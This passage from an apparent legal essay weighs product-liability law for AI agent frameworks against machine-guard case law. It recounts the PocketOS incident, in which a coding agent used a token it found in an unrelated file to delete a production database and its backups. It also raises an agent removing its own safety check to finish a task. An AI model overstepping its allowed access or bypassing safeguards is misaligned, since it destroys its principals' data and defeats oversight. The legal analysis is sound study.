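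This objection is stronger when the alternative removes an option than when it only changes a default. If a sandbox is on by default and an expert can turn it off, the burden in Hand's terms is small, since the expert loses only the time it takes to change a setting. Everyone who never thought about the setting gets the protection. Allowing bypass mode only inside a sandbox puts a much larger burden on the administrator, because the agent can no longer do some of the work unattended. A supplier could reduce that burden by letting the administrator open particular folders to the agent instead of the whole computer.

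Anthropic concedes that automated review is arguably a step backwards for an expert who reads every prompt, because a reviewer that sometimes makes mistakes replaces their own judgment. Claude Code still lets them choose manual approval instead of the new default. But keeping manual approval benefits only users who catch nearly every dangerous command, and many may wrongly believe they do.

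## Foreseeable misuse, removable guards and optional safety equipment

Many workers have lost hands and arms in machines because an employer had removed a guard or declined to buy one. Workers' compensation laws usually prevent them from suing the employer, so they sue the manufacturer. Their cases are the closest legal analogy to an agent whose safeguards someone has switched off. They test two of the argument's premises: that the unsafe configuration is a foreseeable use of the framework, and that warnings do not make up for the lack of a safer design. Nearly all the cases here come from New York, so they do not bind courts in other states.

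### A hole in the safety gate

In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice Division of Package Machinery Co* (1980), the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, ruled for a manufacturer that had known how its customer was defeating a safety feature. Gerald Robinson, aged 17, had been operating a plastic-moulding machine for about three weeks when it closed on his hand. Reed-Prentice, the manufacturer, had covered the moving parts with a gate, and the machine could not run while the gate was open. Robinson's employer wanted to mould beads onto a continuous nylon cord, which the gate did not allow, so it cut a hole of about 6 by 14 inches in the gate's plastic window. The machine could then run with a hand inside.

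Reed-Prentice's representatives had visited the factory shortly before the sale and seen two identical machines with holes in their gates. In a letter, the company complained about the practice and refused to change its design. At trial, an expert described two modifications that would have made it safe to mould beads on a cord. The cheaper one cost $200 on a machine that sold for $28,000, according to Fuchsberg's dissent in *Robinson*.

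The majority overturned the jury's verdict against Reed-Prentice, reasoning that a manufacturer is responsible for the product as it leaves the factory, and this machine was safe then. A manufacturer must allow for foreseeable misuse, so a screwdriver's shank has to be strong enough to pry lids off cans, since people use screwdrivers that way. But the majority held that foreseeability doesn't make a manufacturer liable when someone deliberately defeats a safety feature, because no manufacturer has to make its product "impossible to abuse".

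Under New York law, usage figures therefore help a claimant show foreseeable misuse, but they don't help if the product was substantially modified. Anthropic's figures on how often people use bypass mode are strong evidence for the argument's second premise only if a court sees the mode as a way of using the tool. If the court sees it as a modification, the figures help a claimant no more than Reed-Prentice's letter helped Robinson.

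Fuchsberg would have upheld the verdict on negligence grounds. He compared Reed-Prentice to someone who hands a loaded gun to a young boy, since it sold the machine knowing what the buyer would do with it. Even this theory may be hard to apply to an agent's supplier, because Reed-Prentice knew what one particular customer was doing, while a supplier with usage statistics may know only that some of its customers will be careless. The comparison is closer if the supplier can see that a particular company runs every session in bypass mode on ordinary laptops.

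### Guards that are made to come off

The same court, the New York Court of Appeals, reached a different result in *Lopez v. Precision Papers, Inc* (1986), which involved a forklift with a detachable overhead guard. According to the lower court's opinion, someone had taken the guard off, and a roll of paper fell onto the driver's head while he was unloading a pallet. The Court of Appeals let the claim go ahead because there was evidence that the manufacturer had deliberately built the forklift to work without the guard, which made removing it different from cutting a hole in a fixed guard.

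A bypass flag fits this exception well. OpenAI wrote and documented the Codex flag and gave it a short form, `--yolo`, so a developer who types it is using Codex in a way OpenAI provided for. A later New York decision, *Birriel v F.L. Smithe Machine Co., Inc*, describes the exception as covering products made to "permit or encourage" use without a safety feature. "Encourage" would suit PraisonAI's call server, whose error message suggested turning off the login check.

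The exception removes only the supplier's modification defence. The claimant must still prove that the design was not reasonably safe, and the supplier can point to legitimate uses of bypass mode, such as overnight work in a container that holds nothing valuable. New York courts have accepted a similar argument about table saws. The New York Appellate Digest reports a decision that the lack of an interlock, a device that stops the machine when its guard is off, did not make a saw defective, because an interlock would make some cuts impossible.

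But software can apply an interlock more selectively than a saw can. An agent framework can check for a container before it accepts the flag. This preserves most legitimate uses, though a determined user can get around the check.

*Mackney v. Ford Motor Company*, a 1998 decision by a New York appeals court, shows a limit of the exception. Ford had fitted a tractor with a switch that prevented it from starting in gear. Donald Mackney's employer bypassed the switch. Mackney then started the tractor while standing beside it, and it ran over him. The switch was under a transmission cover held on by 12 bolts. The court concluded that Ford had not designed the switch to be removable and dismissed the claim.

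The closest comparison is a user who downloads an agent's source code, deletes the approval check and runs the altered version. The supplier has a good defence because it never offered a version without the check. A claimant might reply that an open-source licence invites people to change the program. But allowing users to make any change is different from building a mode that works without a particular safeguard. Similarly, a manufacturer that sells a tractor with ordinary bolts does not invite its owner to bypass the starter switch.

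The comparison with *Mackney* is weaker on effort. Twelve bolts are a sign that Ford meant the switch to stay where it was, but removing a software check may take only a one-line change, which a coding agent can make on request. An agent might even remove the check without being asked, in order to finish its task. The reasoning in *Robinson* would not protect the supplier then, because it depends on another person's decision to bypass the safeguard, and here the supplier's own product would have bypassed it.

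Some settings fall between a documented flag and a patch. Suppose developers add an environment variable to skip the login check during their own tests, leave it in the released program and never document it. Users then find the variable and share it on a forum. A jury would have to decide whether the supplier built the program to run without the check, as in a case about a vehicle lift described in the New York Appellate Digest. The lift had lost the plastic cover over its mechanism, and the court could not tell whether the manufacturer had intended people to use it without the cover. A claimant suing over software may have better evidence of intent, such as comments in the code and the supplier's replies to users who asked about the setting.

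### A guard that had already failed

The modification defence also depends on the safeguard having been adequate. In *Hoover v New Holland N. Am., Inc* (2014), the New York Court of Appeals considered an injury caused by a tractor-driven post-hole digger. A 16-year-old girl was helping her stepfather use it when her jacket caught on a rotating part and the machine tore off her arm. The stepfather had borrowed the digger from a farmer who had thrown away its plastic safety shield.

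Smith's shield kept breaking because it hit the ground when he dug deep holes, and after about four years it would no longer stay on. He had not removed it to work faster. A new one cost $40 and took at most half an hour to fit, but he expected it to break too. The companies behind the digger had tested the shield very little. One of them froze a shield and hit it once with a weight, then pushed it once with a force of 270 pounds. None of them tested it against the ground, though an engineer admitted that it had sometimes touched the ground during field trials.

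The court upheld a verdict of about $8.8 million. It held that removing a safety feature does not automatically protect the manufacturer from liability if the feature was badly designed. A jury could find that the shield had stopped protecting anyone before Smith took it off. The digger's makers argued that he had misused the machine by pushing the shield into the ground, but a jury could find that this use was foreseeable. The court did not require every guard to last as long as the machine.

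Judge Smith dissented. He pointed out that the digger carried large warnings against using it without its shields, and that both sides agreed an intact shield would have prevented the accident. He thought the rule in *Robinson* plainly applied.

*Hoover* gives claimants an argument about approval prompts because prompts, like the guard in that case, become less effective with use. In Anthropic's August experiment, people blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, and very few after 50 or more prompts. A developer who turns off the prompts at that point gives up very little protection. Claimants can therefore distinguish *Robinson*, where the gate would have saved Robinson's hand if his employer had left it alone, because the prompts might not have saved the developer's files even if they had stayed on.

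Prompts can fail because of how people use them, as the farmer's shield did, and clicking through prompts is at least as foreseeable as digging a deep hole. This weakens a supplier's reply that a prompt never breaks, since it appears every time and works if the user reads it. The claimant is more likely to struggle with evidence, because a developer who turned off the prompts on the first day, before repetition could have made them ineffective, looks more like Robinson's employer. The argument also doesn't help someone who removed a sandbox, because a sandbox works as well on the fiftieth command as on the first.

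The argument from *Hoover* matters most when a user has removed the prompts in a way the supplier never offered. If the supplier provided a flag to disable them, the claimant can rely on *Lopez* and may not need *Hoover*.

### Safety features that the buyer can decline

Some agents have a sandbox that stays off until the deployer enables it. Such a sandbox is comparable to optional safety equipment, for which New York has a separate rule.

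The rule comes from the New York Court of Appeals' *Scarangella v. Thomas Built* (1999). A school bus reversed into Concetta Scarangella, a driver, in her employer's parking yard. The manufacturer had offered an alarm that sounded whenever a bus reversed. The president of the bus company, who had worked there for over 30 years, knew about the alarm but declined it because "it screams" and the yard's neighbours were already complaining about noise. He told his drivers to use the ordinary horn instead. The court ruled for the manufacturer.

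As the court restated the rule in the New York Court of Appeals' *Passante v Agway Consumer Prods., Inc* (2009), a product is not defective for lacking an optional safety feature if three conditions are met:

1. The buyer knows the product and its use thoroughly, and actually knows that the feature is available.
2. There are normal circumstances of use in which the product is not unreasonably dangerous without the feature.
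3. The buyer is in a position to weigh the benefits and risks of going without it in the buyer's own circumstances.

A bank's security team could meet all three conditions if it examined an agent's built-in sandbox and chose to run the agent on the bank's own isolated machines instead. An ordinary user who has never heard of the sandbox does not meet the first condition, because the buyer must actually know about the feature. A page in the supplier's documentation would not be enough. Mallory Harcourt would not have met this condition either, because she did not know that her Tesla had a PIN setting.

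The rule also fits default settings poorly because it protects the manufacturer when the buyer has made "a well-considered decision". The bus company's president weighed the noise against the danger and declined the alarm. A deployer who installs an agent with its sandbox off by default may not have made any decision about it. A supplier could come closer to the facts of *Scarangella* by asking the deployer to choose during set-up and explaining what each choice allows. The choice would still be weak evidence of a well-considered decision if the deployer did not understand what was being asked.

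The devices in these cases also differ from a sandbox in cost, because they raised the price of each machine. In *Passante*, the cheapest version would have added more than 50% to the price, and the automatic versions would have more than doubled it. Once a supplier has built a sandbox, including it in another copy of the software costs almost nothing, so a deployer saves no money by declining it. This makes it harder for the supplier to justify leaving the sandbox off for everyone.

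### What counts as normal use

Samuel Passante worked on a loading dock with a dock leveler, a hinged platform that bridges the gap between the dock and a truck. To lower it, he had to walk out along it, and at 140 pounds he was too light to bring it down without standing on the hinged lip at its edge. The driver moved the truck while Passante was standing there, the lip dropped, and he fell. His employer had declined to buy a device that locks trucks to the dock.

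The employer knew about the device, so the first condition was met. But the court held, by four votes to three, that the sellers had not shown that the second was met. The manufacturer's sales brochure weakened their case because it described trucks creeping forward "even with the brakes set and the wheels chocked" and drivers pulling away without warning, which were dangers of using the leveler normally.

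Agent suppliers publish similar material, such as Anthropic's advice to keep bypass mode for isolated environments. A claimant could use this advice as the brochure was used in *Passante*, to argue that running an agent on an ordinary laptop without permission prompts or a sandbox is unreasonably dangerous. The supplier would answer that running an agent in a container is also a normal circumstance of use, and that bypass mode is reasonably safe there.

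The judges in *Passante* disagreed on this point. The dissenters thought it was enough that some buyers could safely do without the device, in which case each buyer should decide for itself. The existence of containers would satisfy the second condition under that reading. The majority looked at how people would normally use the leveler, so under its approach the supplier might need to show how many people actually use bypass mode in a container. Anthropic has not published that figure.

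### Hosting companies and rented machines

Many people use an agent that a hosting company has installed for them. The supplier may then argue that the host was the informed buyer, even if the host's customer knew nothing about the settings.

*Fasolas v. Bobcat of New York, Inc.*, decided by the New York Court of Appeals in 2019, partly supports this argument. Fasolas rented a small loader for two days to clear land, and a young tree slid into the open cab and crushed him. The loader cost about $22,000. Bobcat sold a kit with a thick plastic door for $800 to $1,000, but the rental company had not bought one. A lower court had ruled that the optional-equipment rule could never protect a manufacturer that sells to a rental company.

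The Court of Appeals disagreed and ordered a new trial. It reasoned that a rental company can know its customers and control who rents a machine and for what job. The company's employees testified that they asked renters what they planned to do and refused to rent the loader for unsuitable work. The buyer's lack of control over how the renter used the machine was relevant but not decisive. The court left open whether Bobcat had met the three conditions.

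In her dissent, Judge Rivera argued that the renter was the person who needed to know about the door. She doubted that a weekend gardener could weigh the risks after a five-minute explanation. She also noted that the rental company's employees seemed to have learned what the door was for only after the accident, which would defeat the first condition.

For an agent, the answer may differ from one setting to another. A hosting company knows its own network much better than OpenClaw's developers do, so if it opens the gateway to outside traffic and removes the login requirement, it looks like an informed buyer that made a bad choice. But it probably does not know which email accounts its customers will connect or what they will ask the agent to do. Many hosts sign customers up automatically, so nobody asks how they plan to use the agent. A host is therefore badly placed to decide whether a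 customer needs approval prompts or a sandbox.

Bobcat's loader accepted up to 150 attachments, and the court worried that fitting every rented machine with every safety device would make rentals too expensive. An agent's supplier could not easily make the same argument, because it can include every safeguard in every copy of the software and let the host choose among them. The supplier's better objection is that some safeguards conflict with what customers want to do.

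### When a warning is enough

A claimant who loses on design may still be able to sue over a missing warning. In *Liriano v. Hobart Corp* (1998), the New York Court of Appeals held that a manufacturer's protection from design claims over a modified product does not always extend to warning claims. Luis Liriano, a 17-year-old one week into his job, lost his hand and lower forearm in a meat grinder after his employer had removed the guard. According to Bowbeer and Killoran (1999), three rivets had held the guard in place, and the machine had no label warning against using it without the guard. The court thought that the reasons for not requiring manufacturers to design against later alterations were weaker when applied to a duty to warn.

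This could matter to someone whose employer has patched out an agent's safety check, though such a claim is far from certain to succeed. Winston & Strawn's *Second Circuit Upholds Dismissal in Meat Grinder Injury Case* describes a 2024 decision about a butcher's apprentice who lost an arm after his co-workers removed a grinder's guard to speed up the work. A federal appeals court rejected both his design claim and his warning claim.

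In Liriano's case, Hobart argued that nobody needs a warning about the danger of putting a hand in a meat grinder. As Bowbeer and Killoran recount, the federal appeals court that made the final decision responded by comparing warnings to road signs. A "steep grade" sign is of little use on a visibly steep road, but a sign pointing to a flatter route may still help. Similarly, a worker who can see that the grinder is dangerous may not know that it is supposed to have a guard.

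The Codex flag's name warns developers of a risk that many already know about, but doesn't indicate that they could turn off the prompts and keep the sandbox. OpenAI could print that suggestion when someone types the flag.

Bowbeer, a lawyer at the manufacturer 3M, and Killoran objected that the decision would encourage too many warnings about obvious dangers, and that it let a jury assume a label would have worked even though Liriano could not read English. Their first concern is serious for agents, whose users already see too many messages. But a single message about a safer option, shown when the user gives up a protection, adds little to the total. Hobart began putting warnings about the guard on new grinders in 1962, too late for the one that injured Liriano, whereas a software supplier can use an update to add a warning to copies that people already have.

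Where a warning appears also matters. In *Passante*, the instructions hung on a wall of the loading area. An engineer thought the warning should have been on the chain that operated the leveler, and the court let a jury decide whether putting the instructions on the wall was good enough. A security page on a supplier's website is like the instructions on the wall, and a message in the terminal is like a warning on the chain.

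A good warning does not always defeat a design claim. New York used to reject such claims if the danger was obvious, but its highest court abandoned that rule in 1976, according to Lexplug's *Micallef v. Miehle Co*. The Third Restatement takes the same view in comment d to section 2. Rivera explained in her *Fasolas* dissent that manufacturers must remove even obvious dangers if a cost-effective design change would do so. A flag name that plainly states the danger is therefore evidence in the supplier's favour, but it does not defeat the claim by itself.

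Comment l goes further and covers warnings in general. A manufacturer that can reasonably design a risk out of its product must do so instead of leaving much of the risk in place and warning about it. The comment's reason is that warnings may not reach everyone, and people who see them may be inattentive or have little motivation to follow them. In *Martinez*, for example, the tyre carried a label warning against mounting it on the rim size the injured man used, but the manufacturer still lost because a stronger design was available.

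Whether a warning is enough for an agent therefore depends on how much usefulness its users would lose with a safer design. If one flag turns off both the prompts and the sandbox, the supplier can split it into two without making it less useful to developers, so a warning on the combined flag is a weak defence. The same is true of a server with no login by default. But a flag that turns off only the prompts for one session and leaves the sandbox on is hard to make safer without defeating its purpose. A clear warning may then be all the law can reasonably require, at least if the agent cannot reach other people's systems.

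### Outside New York

New Jersey gives manufacturers less room to leave safety to the buyer. *Bexiga v. Havir* (1972) concerned a punch press sold without safety devices, which the industry customarily left to buyers. According to PastPaperHero's *Bexiga v. Havir Mfg. Corp*, the court held that this custom did not by itself end the manufacturer's duty. A jury could infer a defect from the lack of protection unless a safety device would have made the press unusable for its intended purpose. The worker's own carelessness was not a complete defence, because the device's purpose would have been to protect careless workers.

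A supplier that ships an agent without a sandbox and tells deployers to provide their own would have a harder time under this rule. It would have to show that a sandbox would make the agent unusable for its purpose. That is difficult for a coding agent, since Codex already has one, and easier for an assistant whose whole job is to reach its owner's accounts. *Bexiga* does not directly contradict *Scarangella*, because it concerned a device that the manufacturer left out, not one that an informed buyer declined.

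On modified products, Fuchsberg cited a Michigan decision, *Fredericks v. General Motors*, that is hard to reconcile with *Robinson*. A worker in a small tool shop sued the company that had supplied a die set to his employer. The Michigan court held that the company could be liable if it had reason to know that the shop would use the equipment unsafely. Reed-Prentice's letter would have been powerful evidence under that approach.

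The Third Restatement also gives foreseeability a larger role than *Robinson* does. Under comment p to section 2, misuse and modification can bear on whether the design was defective, whether the defect caused the harm, and how to divide responsibility for it. A seller need not guard against conduct so unreasonable, unusual and costly to avoid that requiring it to do so would be unfair. Running Claude Code in bypass mode is not unusual by Anthropic's own figures, and a supplier can reduce the danger cheaply by keeping the sandbox on. Patching an approval check out of the source code is probably much rarer, and the supplier of an open-source agent has no practical way to prevent it.

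## Sharing responsibility among supplier, deployer and user

A supplier that fails to defend its design can still claim that someone else caused the accident. The argument's fifth premise is that the deployer's choice does not remove the supplier's responsibility. American and European law mostly support this premise, but it does not settle how much of the loss the supplier must pay, and an accident may involve several other companies.

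### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use to manage bookings, payments and customers. A coding agent deleted the company's production database, which its customers relied on, on 24 April 2026, the date given in Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given*. The agent was part of Cursor, a coding tool, and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, a cloud company, hosted the database.

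PocketOS's founder, Crane, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing. It hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It used a Railway token, which works like a password for programs, that it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token could also be used to delete volumes. One command erased the production volume and the backups stored in it in nine seconds. The newest other copy that PocketOS could recover was three months old.

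The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect their cars, but the rental businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway replied through its head of solutions. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that Railway recovered all the data and that it keeps "disaster backups" at another site whether or not a customer asks for them, though the deletion had made the backups look unavailable. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup's Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reports that the recovery happened on Sunday evening but left a three-month gap. Crane had described a matching gap before the recovery, so the outlet may have mixed up the two stages. At that point neither Cursor nor Anthropic had made a public statement.

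If Railway is right, the lasting damage was a weekend of disruption and a lot of staff time, losses that product liability law seldom covers. The incident still helps show what each party could have prevented.

| Choice that contributed | Who controlled it | Would a different default have prevented the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent could send commands to outside services | Cursor designed the controls; PocketOS chose the settings | Yes, if a sandbox had blocked Railway's address; a prompt only if someone noticed the danger |
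| The rules against destructive actions were instructions to the model | Cursor and PocketOS | Yes, if software had enforced them |
| The token was in a file that the agent could read | PocketOS | Yes, unless the agent had found another one |
| The token worked across the whole account | Railway designed the options; PocketOS created the token | Yes, if it had covered only domains or only staging |
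| Railway deleted the volume immediately | Railway | Yes, because PocketOS could have cancelled a delayed deletion |
| The ordinary backups were in the same volume | Railway chose the location; PocketOS had no recent copy elsewhere | No, but PocketOS could have restored the data much sooner |

Crane blames Cursor for advertising guardrails that could stop destructive commands, and points out that text in a prompt is "advisory, not enforcing". But he does not say which approval settings the agent used, and a claim against Cursor could depend on them. If PocketOS had kept Cursor's defaults, the complaint would be about an unsafe default. If a developer had allowed all commands to run without approval, it would be about how easily Cursor let them do that.

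The two companies also disagree about the token. Crane says that every Railway token gave full access. Abdelwahab says that customers could limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the set-up process did not make this choice obvious and that "the path of least resistance" gave the token more access than it needed. On his account, the easy misconfigurability was in the cloud service, not the agent framework. Even a token limited to one environment might not have prevented the deletion, because a live service's domains belong to its production environment and PocketOS may have needed a token that worked there. In that case, only a limit on the type of action would have allowed the token to change a domain but not delete a database.

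Railway's deletion controls are the simplest to judge. Its dashboard delayed the deletion of a volume by 48 hours, but its API, which programs use to send commands, deleted the volume immediately. Railway extended the delay to the API within days of the accident. American evidence rules generally stop a claimant from using a later repair to prove a defect, but the dashboard had the delay before the accident, so a claimant could cite the dashboard's delay to show that a safer design was feasible.

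The delay protects only against volume deletion. In a thread on Railway's forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had erased data with a command inside the database asked for the same recovery. A reply explained that Railway's safeguard didn't apply because no volume had been deleted.

### Proving cause and dividing fault

A claimant must first prove factual cause, usually by showing that the harm would not have happened but for the defect. Several choices in the PocketOS case pass this test, since changing any one of them would probably have saved the data. One loss can have many causes, so a court does not have to pick just one.

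However, the claimant has to show that the safer design would more likely than not have prevented the loss. This is hard for anyone who blames a missing approval prompt. In Anthropic's August experiment, people approved most of the dangerous commands, which suggests a prompt would probably have failed. PocketOS could answer that its own developers would have recognised a command called `volumeDelete`. A claim that Cursor should have used an automated reviewer would be easier to prove, since Anthropic's reviewer caught most of the same commands. The claim against Railway would be easier still, because Crane contacted the company within ten minutes and would have had almost the whole 48 hours to cancel the deletion.

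A defendant can also argue that an intervening cause, a later act by someone else, broke the link between the defect and the harm. Foreseeable carelessness usually does not break that link. In a case about Tesla's Autopilot, the claimants argued that the driver's conduct would have to be "highly unusual, extraordinary, or bizarre" to relieve the manufacturer of liability. Anthropic's usage figures indicate that loosening an agent's permissions is too common to meet that standard.

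In a claim against Cursor, the company would have a weak argument that the agent's decision was an intervening cause, because the agent is Cursor's own product. Railway has a better argument, since the agent belonged to another company, but Railway was encouraging customers to connect agents to its platform. According to Crane, Railway's chief executive first responded that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible" and that "We have evals for this", which suggests that Railway had foreseen this kind of accident.

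When several parties cause a loss, most American states let a jury divide the fault among them in percentages, under a rule called comparative fault. Suppose a rental business lost $30,000 in the PocketOS incident and the law allowed it to recover that kind of loss. A jury might put 50% of the fault on Railway, 35% on PocketOS and 15% on Cursor. (These figures are invented.) In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the business would collect $15,000 from Railway, $10,500 from PocketOS and $4,500 from Cursor. If PocketOS went bankrupt, the business would lose the $10,500. Where defendants are jointly liable, the business could collect the full $30,000 from Railway, which would then have to pursue the other two for their shares.

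If PocketOS sued for its own losses, its share of the fault would also reduce what it received. In many states, a claimant with more than half of the fault recovers nothing in a negligence case, so a deployer can prove that an agent framework was defective and still receive no money.

### A third of the fault for Tesla

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury had to divide fault between a careless user and the supplier of an automated system. In April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

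Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that Autopilot needed an attentive driver and that Tesla's instructions limited it to divided highways without cross traffic. But the software let drivers use it on an ordinary two-lane road. If a driver ignored enough warnings to pay attention, Autopilot switched itself off, but the driver could restore it by putting the car in park and back into drive. McGee had lost Autopilot this way 23 times in three months, including once on that journey.

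The claimants' experts proposed disabling Autopilot for a week after three such incidents and limiting it to the roads it was meant for. General Motors already limited its own system to suitable highways, and Tesla's expert admitted that Tesla could have done the same. Tesla replied that the claimants' real complaint was that Autopilot "does not prevent drivers from being irresponsible".

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) sent the design claim to a jury. It rejected Tesla's argument that McGee was the only cause, partly because of evidence that Autopilot's design had made drivers complacent. On that view, the user's carelessness was among the dangers the design created, so it could not excuse the design. The same reasoning would help a claimant who argued that an agent's constant prompts had taught its users to click "yes".

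In August 2025, the jury put 33% of the responsibility on Tesla. Tesla's share of the roughly $129 million in compensatory damages was $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). McGee had already settled with the claimants for an undisclosed amount, so Tesla did not have to pay his share. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, so Tesla owed more than the entire compensatory loss even though the jury had assigned it only a third of the fault.

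Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending. The Chamber's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in July, urges the appeals court to reverse. The brief argues that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, that McGee was overriding Autopilot by pressing the accelerator, and that the verdict punishes Tesla for offering a safety feature without adding others. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to overturn the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages.

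The supplier of an agent with an optional sandbox could also make the argument about safety features, saying that liability would discourage it from offering the sandbox. But Tesla's alleged faults included letting people use Autopilot where it was unsafe. The closest equivalent in an agent framework is a bypass mode that runs on an ordinary laptop even though the supplier recommends it only for containers.

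The verdict does not set a standard share for suppliers. Another jury might have chosen 10% or 60%, and who was harmed probably matters. Marquette University Law School notes that in an earlier Autopilot trial, which Tesla won, the claimant was a driver who had been drinking. Benavides and Angulo, the people beside the parked SUV, had done nothing wrong. PocketOS is more like the driver, while its rental customers are closer to Benavides and Angulo.

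### Suppliers of parts and expert users

Cursor's agent used Anthropic's model, which raises the question of whether Anthropic should share the loss. American law has a component-supplier doctrine for such cases. Under the Third Restatement, the supplier of a part is liable if the part itself is defective, or if the supplier played a substantial role in integrating the part into the finished product and the integration made the product defective. Otherwise, the company that designed the finished product is responsible for how the parts work together.

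If Anthropic only sold access to the model and Cursor designed the permission checks, a claimant would have to show that the model itself was defective. The model had broken written rules against destructive actions, and Crane published the model's written admission of this. That admission is poor evidence of what went wrong, because a model writes such text after the event and may produce a plausible story. Anthropic could also argue that developers of agent frameworks know models make mistakes and so need to enforce limits on them. This argument would shift responsibility to Cursor, but it would not help Anthropic in a case about Claude Code, where Anthropic supplies both the model and the permission checks.

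Railway was not a component supplier, because PocketOS connected Railway's service to Cursor's tool and neither product was part of the other. Railway and Cursor would each be responsible for the design of their own product.

The sophisticated-user doctrine protects a supplier from liability for failing to warn an expert about a danger that people in the expert's trade should already know. The Supreme Court of California adopted it in *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), a case brought by an air-conditioning technician who had inhaled toxic gas from heated refrigerant. The test is what trained technicians should know, regardless of what this one knew, so Crane's statement that he had no idea what the token could do would not by itself defeat the defence. Railway's admission that its set-up process did not make the choice obvious would help him more, because it suggests that other developers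 could have made the same mistake.

For agent frameworks, the defence is strongest when the danger is common knowledge. Developers should know that bypass mode is risky, but they may not know that one click has saved a permission for every later session. The defence applies mainly to claims about warnings, so a supplier could still lose a design claim. It would not apply to the rental businesses, which had no expertise in either product.

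### Contracts that pass the loss on

Suppliers often use contracts to shift losses before an accident happens. A disclaimer denies responsibility, and a cap limits what the supplier pays, sometimes to the price of the subscription. An indemnity goes further and requires the customer to reimburse the supplier if a third party sues. JPMorgan Chase's reported warning to customers who give an agent their login details works like a disclaimer, but it protects the bank rather than the agent's supplier.

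American courts usually enforce liability caps between businesses when the loss is financial, so the caps are a serious obstacle for a company like PocketOS. Courts are much less willing to enforce them when a product injures someone. Under the Third Restatement, a disclaimer does not defeat a valid product liability claim for harm to a person.

A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it. The rental businesses had contracts with PocketOS, so a cap in Cursor's terms would not limit a claim they brought against Cursor. If Cursor paid such a claim and its terms contained an indemnity, it could ask PocketOS for the money back, but it could recover only as much as PocketOS could afford to pay.

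The European Union's new product liability directive is stricter. It forbids terms that exclude or limit a supplier's liability to an injured person, and two suppliers who are liable for the same damage can each owe the victim the full amount. A third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce a supplier's liability to the victim, though the victim's own fault can. If *Benavides* had been decided under these rules, Angulo could have claimed his full compensation from Tesla, which would then have had to recover McGee's share from McGee.

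Under the directive, a deployer's carelessness would not reduce what a supplier owes an injured third party. Companies can still divide the cost among themselves by contract. PocketOS could not rely on these protections, because the directive does not cover a company's loss of business data.

### Three ways to divide a loss

Under comparative fault, a jury divides the loss but has little guidance on the percentages. Of the several principles scholars have proposed, Herbosch's would place responsibility on whoever is best placed to prevent the harm. In the PocketOS incident, that is first Railway, which already had the 48-hour delay in its dashboard. Adding it to the API would have protected every customer from every agent and from their own mistakes. PocketOS comes next, since it could have removed the token from the file or kept a recent backup elsewhere. Cursor comes last because it would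 have had to stop one harmful command among many that looked similar, although a sandbox would have made this easier.

This principle works well when one party can prevent the harm much more easily than the others. It is less helpful when several precautions are worth taking at once, as they were here. A company that stores live data should keep a separate backup even if its cloud provider delays deletions, because a disk can fail or a developer can type the wrong command.

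A different approach starts with what the developer could foresee. Under American negligence law, a developer might escape liability by saying that nobody could have predicted exactly how the accident happened. Oregon courts effectively assume that a developer owes a duty of care, while New York courts look closely at the facts, which gives a developer an early chance to have the case dismissed. In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) argues that courts like New York's should treat any personal injury from an agent's misuse, misalignment or malfunction as foreseeable at this first stage. Abungu reasons that developers chose complex, opaque models because they perform better, so they should not benefit from the resulting unpredictability.

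The developers of a coding agent could say that they never imagined it would find a token in an unrelated file and use it to delete a database. Under Abungu's approach, that defence would fail, because an agent damaging what it can reach is a familiar kind of accident. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, expects that jurors may treat even unexpected behaviour by an AI system as a foreseeable result of poor safeguards.

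But the proposal covers only personal injury claims against AI developers, so it would not apply to PocketOS's lost bookings or to claims against Railway. Even if courts extended it, a claimant would still have to prove that the defendant was careless and caused the loss. Foreseeability is also no basis for dividing the loss among Cursor, Railway and PocketOS, because all three could have foreseen that an agent with a powerful token might misuse it.

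Liability could instead depend on who controlled the agent and authorised its actions. This seems to favour suppliers, since PocketOS chose the agent, gave it access to the files and created the token. But PocketOS had asked for work in staging and never asked the agent to delete anything. Abdelwahab explains that Railway's API accepted the command because it came with a valid token. The deletion was technically authorised, but nobody at PocketOS had knowingly approved it.

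Easily misconfigured software tends to create this gap between what people permit and what they think they have permitted. If authorisation means whatever the settings allow, the principle places nearly all of the loss on the deployer, even when the supplier's design misled it. If authorisation means what the deployer knowingly allowed, the party that created the misunderstanding should bear more of the loss. The second reading works better for a saved rule or a token with hidden powers. The two readings give almost the same result when a developer types a flag containing the word "dangerously".

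On these facts, PocketOS bears a substantial share of the responsibility under all three principles, and the first and third make a stronger case against Railway than against Cursor. The fifth premise still holds, since PocketOS's mistakes would not by themselves clear either company. But to recover most of the loss from Cursor, as the supplier of the agent framework, a claimant would need better evidence about Cursor's settings.

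### Whether deployers would stop taking care

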